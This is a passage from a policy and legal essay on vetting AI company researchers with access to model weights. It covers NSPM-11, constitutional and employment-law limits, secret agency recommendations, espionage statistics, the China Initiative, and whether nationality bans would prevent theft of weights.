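A contract can also give an official control over who keeps a job. In a case that the Department of Justice published, a contractor said it had dismissed a worker in February 1992 because Army contracting officers insisted, citing the security rules in its contract. The company said it had protested without success.

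Agencies can require background checks for unclassified work too. According to the law firm Steptoe, an August 2026 presidential memorandum requires private companies that want to run cyber operations against foreign criminals to pass vetting that includes background checks on their personnel, and to sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The government could set similar terms for AI companies that want something from it, such as intelligence about hackers.

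### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, contains a broader offer of help. The memorandum is mostly about the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, but Section 4(c) directs several of them to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI technologies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", among other kinds of help.

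The words "willing" and "may" make participation in vetting optional for both sides. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) also describes the partnerships as voluntary. The memorandum requires agencies to act consistently with existing law, so it does not lift any limit on what a company may ask its staff. It also imposes no security requirement on AI researchers, so it does not trigger section 703(g).

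It also leaves open what the help would be. An agency might train a company's investigators, warn the company about a false identity, compare candidates' names with intelligence files, or carry out investigations itself. Training raises few legal problems, but comparing names with secret files could end someone's career without their ever learning why.

The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships. As of early December 2026, they appear not to have publicly announced any vetting program for AI companies, though one could exist without an announcement. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the government's safety process with the companies are confidential. In August, when the National Security Agency (NSA) described its role in testing AI models, its deputy director did not say which companies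 were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The government's other AI measures in 2026 do not fill the gap. An executive order of June 2 asks developers to give the government early access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a provision that makes the access agreements subject to requirements including "insider-risk" ones. That could become a basis for vetting the people who handle a model during early access, including government staff, but it would not cover a company's whole research team. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as widening voluntary oversight without requiring a license.

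On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with the president. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

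The companies have close informal ties to the security agencies. Constantin notes that a former head of the NSA sits on OpenAI's board, and that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

### A new statute

Congress could go much further than the memorandum by ordering AI companies to vet everyone who can copy the weights. It could also give those companies access to FBI records and say which state laws no longer apply. A federal security program of this kind could satisfy section 703(g), and regulations under it could satisfy California's "security regulations" clause.

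Even if the law required AI companies to vet their staff, they could not use the polygraph and credit-reporting exceptions unless Congress also amended those exceptions. For example, a company would still have to show a rejected candidate an outside firm's report.

Congress could also make model weights secret. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapon design from the moment someone creates it, even if the government did not produce or pay for it. A similar law for model weights would require people who work on them to have security clearances. It would also exclude most foreign researchers, and judges might ask whether Congress can classify a private company's research. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

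Current proposals are less detailed on staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, modeled on those at large banks and nuclear plants. They would check whether a company's safeguards protect its models from theft, but the proposal has no rules on vetting employees. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen urges Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law but does not mention the memo's offer of help with vetting.

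### A recommendation without the evidence

Khawam and Schnabel suggest in Just Security that agencies keep sensitive findings and give companies only a recommendation. This would not need a new statute. A company would send an agency the names of people it wanted to give access to its model weights, and the agency would answer yes or no.

This has several advantages. Intelligence agencies know things that no background firm can find, such as which talent scouts work for a foreign ministry. They would not have to reveal their sources to a company that might have a spy on its staff. Employees would gain some privacy, because their managers would never see a file on their relatives. The arrangement would also avoid some of the friction with California's law on background reports, without the override that Lyons wants from Congress.

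The main objection is that a company could reject someone on secret evidence. Suppose an agency confuses A with a Chinese army officer whose name is spelled the same in English, and advises the company not to give A access. The company cannot tell A the reason because it does not know it, so A cannot correct the mistake.

The company is also unlikely to overrule the agency. If it ignored the advice and A later stole the weights, its executives would have to explain that decision to shareholders and Congress, whereas most of the harm from following mistaken advice would fall on A. The agency's recommendation would effectively be a veto for which neither the agency nor the company would have to take responsibility.

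The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. The Navy revoked his clearance because of statements from informants whom he could not question, and his employer let him go. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized the government to revoke his clearance without letting him confront the witnesses.

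President Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865 in 1960, giving contractors' employees a way to contest the government's case for refusing them a security clearance. In one decision from the early 2000s, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals had sent the applicant a detailed statement of reasons. In another from the same period, the government submitted ten exhibits, and the applicant testified and submitted four. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance therefore normally learns what the concern is.

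The no-fly list is an even closer comparison, because private airlines turn people away based on government files the airlines have not seen. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that the government's complaints procedure was unconstitutional because it gave people no reasons and no real chance to reply. The government then agreed to tell citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list, and to give some of them an unclassified summary of the reasons.

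A vetting program for AI companies could start with the same protections. The agency could tell A the general concern, such as "service in a foreign military", and have someone who did not make the recommendation consider A's reply. In hard cases, a lawyer with a clearance could see the file on A's behalf. The company could also treat a negative answer as a reason to ask A questions before deciding. These steps would not require the agency to name a source, but they could still help a real spy.

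### Constitutional limits

Once the government directs the checks, the US Constitution applies to them, but it limits questions less than California's employment laws do.

*NASA v. Nelson* (2011) began at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA site that the California Institute of Technology runs. NASA had changed its contract with the university to require background checks, and 28 of the university's employees objected. Employees had to state on a form whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year and, if so, whether they had received treatment. Their references received another form requesting adverse information on matters such as honesty and mental stability. Anyone who refused the checks would lose access to the laboratory and probably their job.

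The Supreme Court ruled for NASA without dissent. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some right to keep personal information private. The Court still found the questions lawful because they were reasonable for an employer to ask and because the Privacy Act limits what agencies may do with the answers. NASA did not have to prove that it needed every question. Two justices thought the Constitution protects no such right to privacy.

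The government may ask contractors' staff some questions that their employer may not. For example, an AI company that asked an applicant about drug treatment before making an offer would violate the ADA.

*Nelson* would support a similar check on AI researchers who work in federal buildings or on federal contracts. It is weaker support for a program covering a company's commercial research, because the Court relied on the government's freedom to manage its own operations, and the company's model weights and offices do not belong to the government. The Privacy Act also would generally not restrict what the company did with any answers it kept.

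Other constitutional rights would limit the checks more. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to work at defense facilities, because it covered passive members as well as active ones and applied to every job, however unimportant. A federal rule that kept everyone in a group opposed to AI development away from the weights would face the same objection.

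The Constitution can also cover a private company's checks on its staff if the government is sufficiently involved. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches, including some that federal rules allowed but did not require. It upheld the tests as reasonable.

A court would apply its strictest test to a government program that singled out Americans born in China. But federal officials have more freedom to treat citizens and non-citizens differently.

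### What an employee could do

If an agency confused A with the army officer, A could sue the company under Title VII, section 1981 or FEHA. Section 703(g) would not protect the company, because it covers requirements and the agency only made a recommendation. But A would have to prove that the company acted because of A's origin or ancestry, and the company could truthfully reply that it had followed the agency's advice. The government could also ask the judge to keep the file out of the case as a state secret.

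Suing the agency would be difficult too. Federal law generally allows lawsuits only over an agency's final decisions, and the government would argue that the final decision was the company's. NSPM-11 expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

A could still argue that the agency had violated the Constitution. A legal analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website cites *U.S. Information Agency v. Krc* (1990), in which an appeals court let a foreign service officer pursue a claim of unconstitutional discrimination over a security decision. If A won, a judge could order the agency to reconsider. Compensation is unlikely, because the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue federal officials personally for violating the Constitution.

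The Privacy Act lets people see and correct the records that agencies keep on them, but agencies can exempt classified and investigative files. The Act covers only citizens and permanent residents.

A's best chance might be to persuade the company to ask the agency to check again. A could offer a birth certificate, a full work history and the Chinese characters of A's name, which would probably clear up the confusion. But the agency would have to be willing to look, and A would have to guess that mistaken identity was the problem.

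## The dispute over scrutiny of foreign-national researchers

A rule can be illegal and still make a company safer, so it is worth asking whether closer scrutiny of foreign researchers would protect AI models. The case for it has four parts:

1. Some foreign states pressure their citizens, and their citizens' relatives at home, to hand over technology.
2. A researcher's nationality therefore shows whether they are exposed to that pressure.
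3. Keeping exposed researchers away from the most sensitive work would prevent serious losses.
4. Those losses would be worse than the cost in talent and fairness.

The argument depends on all four claims. Someone can accept that China pressures its citizens and still think a rule based on citizenship would exclude the wrong people.

### What officials and companies have said

Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, raised the issue in a 2026 court declaration about Anthropic. According to JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, he wrote that the company employs "a large number of foreign nationals", many of them from China, and that this adds to the risk if those employees comply with China's National Intelligence Law.

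Michael conceded that other major AI labs working with the Pentagon may have similar risks, but thought their security practices and trustworthy behavior reduced them. He said Anthropic was different because of its leadership, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. By this reasoning, two companies with the same number of Chinese researchers can pose different risks depending on who runs them, so the declaration is weak support for a rule based on nationality alone.

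Administration officials floated barring foreign employees of US labs from using frontier models at all, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. The industry objected, and the idea did not appear in the executive order of June 2026. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that month briefly had a similar effect for two models.

Lyons, the former CIA officer who wants Congress to let technology companies check employees for foreign influence, does not propose a ban. He testified that any new law should target "the party-state apparatus, not the Chinese people", and that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of their government's methods. He also wants protection, and in some cases immigration benefits, for researchers who report coercion.

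OpenAI would have a lot to lose from a ban. ClearanceJobs reports that Katrina Mulligan, the company's director of national security partnerships, told a security conference that "roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons". She called the mix of worldviews "both powerful and complicated". If Mulligan used the term as export law does, roughly half of OpenAI's researchers are foreign persons like C. If she meant everyone who is not a citizen, that half also includes people like B.

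Asian American civil-rights groups object to the effect of this scrutiny on citizens as well as foreigners. In 2025 several of them, including the Asian American Scholar Forum, opposed an attempt in the House of Representatives to revive the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ended in 2022. They argued that the program had encouraged racial profiling and frightened scientists away from legitimate research.

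### Pressure from foreign states

There is good evidence that China pressures people abroad through their families. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. Chinese officials had the man's 82-year-old father flown to the United States to persuade him. The campaign was not an attempt to obtain trade secrets.

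Public evidence of the same methods in technology theft is thinner. The most relevant case for AI companies is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 on fourteen counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Lyons says Ding stole more than two thousand pages, including designs for Google's AI chips. But prosecutors described him as ambitious rather than frightened. While still at Google, he founded a start-up in China and applied to a government talent program. Lyons says he openly advertised the stolen designs to investors as his company's advantage.

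Money and prestige may explain more thefts than threats do. Lyons himself stresses that China's talent programs offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, which can tempt people of any nationality. Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist, had a contract with a Chinese university for up to $50,000 a month. In 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offenses and of lying to federal investigators about his ties to a Chinese talent program, but prosecutors did not charge him with spying.

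Successful coercion would also leave few traces, because a researcher who gives in to a threat against a parent has good reason to keep quiet. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that coercion is rare among technology workers.

Saudi Arabia has recruited inside an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Prosecutors also charged a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up thousands of users' accounts for the Saudi government, but he had left for Saudi Arabia in 2015. A rule barring Saudi citizens would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo, who was an American citizen.

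### China's National Intelligence Law

Supporters of closer scrutiny often cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. Lyons reads the law to mean that Chinese citizens who refuse face imprisonment.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires cooperation with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's rights. Article 28 punishes obstruction of intelligence work with a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and with prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law does not specify whether politely declining a request counts as obstruction, or how the duty applies to a citizen living in California.

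When lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, relied on limits like these, the American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the limits matter little because no Chinese court is likely to stop the security services from getting something they badly want. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, has also argued that the statute matters less than people think, since the government could pressure people long before 2017.

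If Clarke and Daum are right, the law cannot be the reason to worry about C more than A. The law formally covers C and not A, because China does not recognize dual nationality and treats a citizen who settles abroad and naturalizes there as no longer Chinese. But an officer who wanted to threaten someone would care about whom he could reach. A has retired parents in Chengdu. If C's whole family had moved to Vancouver, the officer would have more leverage over A, despite A's American citizenship.

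### Who commits espionage

Several researchers have counted known spies. Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center, covers only American citizens. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, which generally favors immigration, published a study in 2021 of people of any nationality who committed espionage or related crimes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a list of reported Chinese espionage against the United States.

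| Count | Period | Known cases | Foreign connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig | 1947–2007 | 173 Americans, of whom 37 began spying in or after 1990 | About 35% of the 37 were naturalized citizens |
| Nowrasteh | 1990–2019 | 1,485 people | 890 of them, or 60%, were born abroad |
| CSIS | 2000–2023 | 224 incidents | 49% involved Chinese soldiers or officials, 41% private Chinese citizens and 10% other people |

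These figures are some evidence that nationality is informative. Immigrants made up between 8% and 14% of the US population over the period Nowrasteh studied, but 60% of the known offenders. Naturalized citizens, who made up less than a tenth of adult citizens, were also well overrepresented in Herbig's most recent group. More than half of that group had relatives or close friends abroad, and divided loyalty was a more common motive than in earlier decades.

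The absolute numbers are tiny, however. Nowrasteh's 890 offenders come to about 30 a year from an immigrant population that grew from roughly 20 million to 45 million, or about one immigrant in a million each year. Herbig's group of 37 included 13 naturalized citizens (35%) over 18 years. Both studies also found many American-born offenders, 583 in Nowrasteh's count.

The espionage rate among all immigrants is a poor guide to the rate among AI researchers, because foreign intelligence services have far more reason to approach someone who can copy a frontier model's weights than to approach most immigrants. The rate among researchers with that access must be higher than one in a million, for foreigners and Americans alike, but nobody knows how much higher. Estimating it would require knowing how many people of each nationality have access to such secrets, which no public data set records.

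None of the three counts matches the choice an AI company faces. Herbig's leaves out noncitizens such as B and C. Nowrasteh's puts a Chinese student in the same group as a Canadian who has lived in Ohio for forty years, and private firms were the victims in only about one in six of his cases. The CSIS count starts from incidents already linked to China, so its percentages describe the people who spy for China and don't measure what share of Chinese researchers are spies.

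### What prosecutions leave out

All these counts depend on somebody being caught. Lyons says the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. He gives no source for the number of incidents, but he offers plausible reasons why companies do not report thefts. A company that reports a theft may lose access to the Chinese market, its share price may fall, and it usually receives nothing from the prosecution. US accounting rules often do not require it to disclose the loss, because it cannot estimate what the stolen technology will be worth to a competitor.

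Underreporting means there are more spies than the counts show, but it does not reveal who the uncounted ones are. The published figures understate the Chinese share if thieves working for China hide better than others, and overstate it if investigators look hardest at Chinese employees. Both could be true at once, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

The choice of which crime to count also affects the result. An engineer who takes files to a Chinese company may be charged with espionage, while one who takes them to a rival across town will usually face only a civil lawsuit. The second engineer does not appear in the espionage figures, although the employer may lose just as much. An AI company worried about losing its lead to a competitor in San Francisco should therefore be careful about using these figures to decide whom to watch.

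### How much a ban would prevent

A successful theft can ruin a company. Lyons's best example is American Superconductor, a Massachusetts firm that wrote control software for wind turbines. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel, paid an American Superconductor employee for the source code and then stopped buying from the firm. American Superconductor lost more than a billion dollars in market value and shrank from over 900 employees to under 300. A copy of a leading AI model could be worth far more than turbine software.

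But the employee Sinovel recruited, Dejan Karabasevic, was a Serbian engineer who worked in Austria, so a rule against Chinese nationals would not have stopped him. Lyons's next example, the Canadian telecommunications company Nortel, lost its secrets to outside hackers. Ding's case and three thefts from Apple's self-driving car project, which Lyons also describes, look more like the danger a nationality rule is meant to prevent.

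China has also recruited Americans who passed a full government background investigation. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer deep in debt, sold secrets to Chinese intelligence and received a 20-year sentence in 2019. Ron Hansen, formerly of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was sentenced to ten years in 2019 for trying to do the same. If US labs allowed only Americans to work near their model weights, foreign services would look for Americans with debts or grudges, as they did with the CIA.

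The alternative to a ban is to control what every employee can do. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers drew this lesson from the OpenAI arrest and called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. The Ding case also supports such limits. Ding copied files for about a year without being stopped, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China. Better checks on file transfers and badges would have made the copying and the false badge scans harder for an employee of any nationality.

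Suppose a hypothetical company has 2,000 researchers, half of them foreign persons as defined in export law. Over ten years, one US person and five foreign persons would try to steal the weights. The foreign researchers would then be five times as likely as the US researchers to attempt theft. A ban on employing foreign persons as researchers would stop five of the six thieves, but it would also exclude 995 honest people.

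If requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would stop two-thirds of thieves, whoever they are, that rule would prevent four of the six thefts and exclude nobody. Adding the ban would prevent at most 1.7 of the roughly two remaining thefts, and would still exclude 995 honest researchers. It would probably prevent fewer, because a foreign service that lost its five recruits would look for replacements among the people who still had access.

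Different numbers could make the ban look better. If the two-person rule stopped hardly anyone, or if a single theft would let a hostile state build weapons it could not otherwise build, a supporter of the ban could reasonably accept very serious drawbacks to prevent one more theft. Much of the dispute is about how dangerous stolen weights would be and how well technical controls work, and the evidence on both is poor.

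The ban makes most sense for a handful of posts, where excluding a few people would lose the company little talent. But with so few posts, the company can also check who pays each person, whom they owe and whether anyone has threatened their family. Once it knows those things, their nationality adds little. Nationality is most useful as a shortcut when there are too many people to assess individually, but using it then also excludes the most innocent people.

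### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft by China. It is the closest thing to a test of concentrating scrutiny on one group, although the department said it was pursuing a government, not an ethnic group.

MIT Technology Review built a database of the cases in 2021 because the department had never published a full list. It found 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China on grant forms. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by then. Some of the rest still had cases pending, and some, including accused hackers, were in China and out of reach.

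Some of the people prosecuted under the initiative were real thieves. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing and then asked him for information about jet engines. The engineer, who was born in China, helped the FBI trap Xu, and a jury convicted Xu in 2021. The same year, another jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist, of stealing formulas for the coatings inside drink cans. She was a naturalized US citizen, so a ban on foreign persons would not have applied to her.

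The scrutiny also seriously harmed people who turned out to be innocent of the charges. FBI agents watched Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen who taught engineering at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years. Prosecutors charged him with hiding a link to a Chinese university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The university had already fired him but later gave him his job back.

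Gang Chen, an MIT professor and naturalized US citizen, was arrested in January 2021 for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China in a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose them.

When the department ended the program, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors were biased. But he accepted that grouping cases under the program's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He did not think the threat had gone away. Prosecutions for trade secret theft continued, including Ding's.

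A study covering a longer period suggests that the problem began before the initiative. Andrew Kim, a law professor, examined 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act, with 187 defendants, from 1997 to 2015. He estimated each defendant's ethnicity from their name. From 2009, people of Chinese descent made up 52% of those charged, about three times their earlier share. Of all defendants with Chinese names, 21% were never proven guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Those convicted received an average of 25 months in prison, compared with 11 months for convicted defendants with Western names.

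Kim argues that investigators needed less evidence before accusing someone with a Chinese name. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. Cases involving China may be harder to win because witnesses and documents are abroad. Thefts for a foreign government may also deserve longer sentences. Still, if accusations against one group fail twice as often, a company should ask whether its own security team might make the same mistake. Its employees would have less protection than Hu or Chen, who had a judge and a lawyer.

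### Fear among scientists

The harm reached well beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending, and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2023.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Have thought about leaving the country | 61% |
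| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had received one) | 45% |
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative, ran the survey. Scientists chose whether to answer, and worried ones were probably more likely to do so, so the true shares may be lower. The respondents were also academics, many of whom depended on federal grants. An AI researcher with a large salary and competing offers may be less afraid, but can also leave more easily.

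To measure actual departures as well as intentions, Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' published affiliations. They counted about 900 scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a faster rise after 2018. The initiative may have caused some of that increase. But Chinese universities were also improving and paying more, and the pandemic disrupted many careers, so the study cannot show how many people would have stayed without the initiative.

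Fear can also make a company less secure, because employees who expect to lose their access if they report pressure from a foreign official have good reason to say nothing. Lyons wants protection for researchers who report coercion, which would be hard to combine with a policy that treats all foreign-national researchers as suspects.

### What US companies would lose

American AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. Just Security quotes a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group is much wider than foreign persons, because it includes naturalized citizens such as A and could include an American who took a degree in London. A ban on foreign persons would remove far fewer than 70%, though still about half of OpenAI's research team if Mulligan was using the legal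 term.

The supply of future researchers is also partly foreign. Oschinski et al. (2025) note that more than half of those who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States from 2015 through 2017 were foreign nationals. Those graduates are now old enough to lead research teams. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, argues that foreign-born researchers drive America's advantage in AI but that the administration has not made them a priority. When asked about the administration's approach to recruiting the world's best AI researchers, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, largely avoided the question.

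It is less clear where excluded researchers would go. Just Security warns that they would join foreign competitors and names China as the main alternative. China has tried to attract them. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, introduced while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire from abroad. But it also reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved in the opposite direction.

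Both sides can cite that ratio. It suggests that the United States could become somewhat less welcoming and still attract more researchers than it lost. It also shows how much the country gains from the present arrangement and could lose under a ban. And a French or Indian researcher who would never move to Beijing might happily move to London or Toronto, while a Chinese researcher has family, language and job offers at home.

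The best-known example of such a loss is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of being a Communist. It kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile program. His case may not be typical, and he might have gone home anyway. But he took his knowledge with him, as would a researcher pushed out by a ban after three years of training frontier models.

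Unfairness is a separate objection to the restrictions, and people disagree about how much weight to give it. Supporters of restrictions can point out that nobody has a right to handle a company's secrets, and the government already reserves clearances for citizens without much public objection. Critics reply that a government job involves loyalty to the state, while a job at an AI company is an ordinary private one. C also cannot escape the restriction by working hard or behaving well, and may wait many years for a green card. Both sides have a point, but the unfairness objection is much stronger when a ban covers every research job than when it covers ten posts.

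### Who a ban would miss

A ban on foreign persons would affect the three candidates very differently and would not cover a fourth, D, who was born in Ohio.

| Candidate | Effect of the ban | How a foreign state might still reach them |
|---|---|---|
| A, US citizen born in China | Keeps access | Parents in China |
| B, Saudi citizen with a green card | Keeps access | Relatives, property or officials in Saudi Arabia |
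| C, Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Loses access | Relatives in China, plus Chinese law on paper |
| D, US citizen born in Ohio | Keeps access | Money, blackmail or political conviction |

The ban would remove C even if C had no relatives left in China and had never taken a payment from anyone there. It would keep A, whose parents Chinese officials could easily reach. Extending the ban to everyone born in China would exclude A too, but it would plainly discriminate against a US citizen and would still leave B and D.

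The ban would also not have covered the engineer whose case renewed the dispute, whom the Department of Justice accuses of recording OpenAI's meetings. According to his lawyers, he had a green card, so he was in B's position, not C's. A company could ban permanent residents as well, but it would then have to explain why it still trusted someone who had become a citizen a month earlier.

D is the hardest case for supporters of the ban. D might have large gambling debts that a competitor offers to pay in exchange for the training code, or D might be an executive who wants a model to obey D alone. Neither plan involves a foreign state, and D would pass any test of nationality or foreign ties. A security team that had spent the year investigating people like C might have had little time to notice D.
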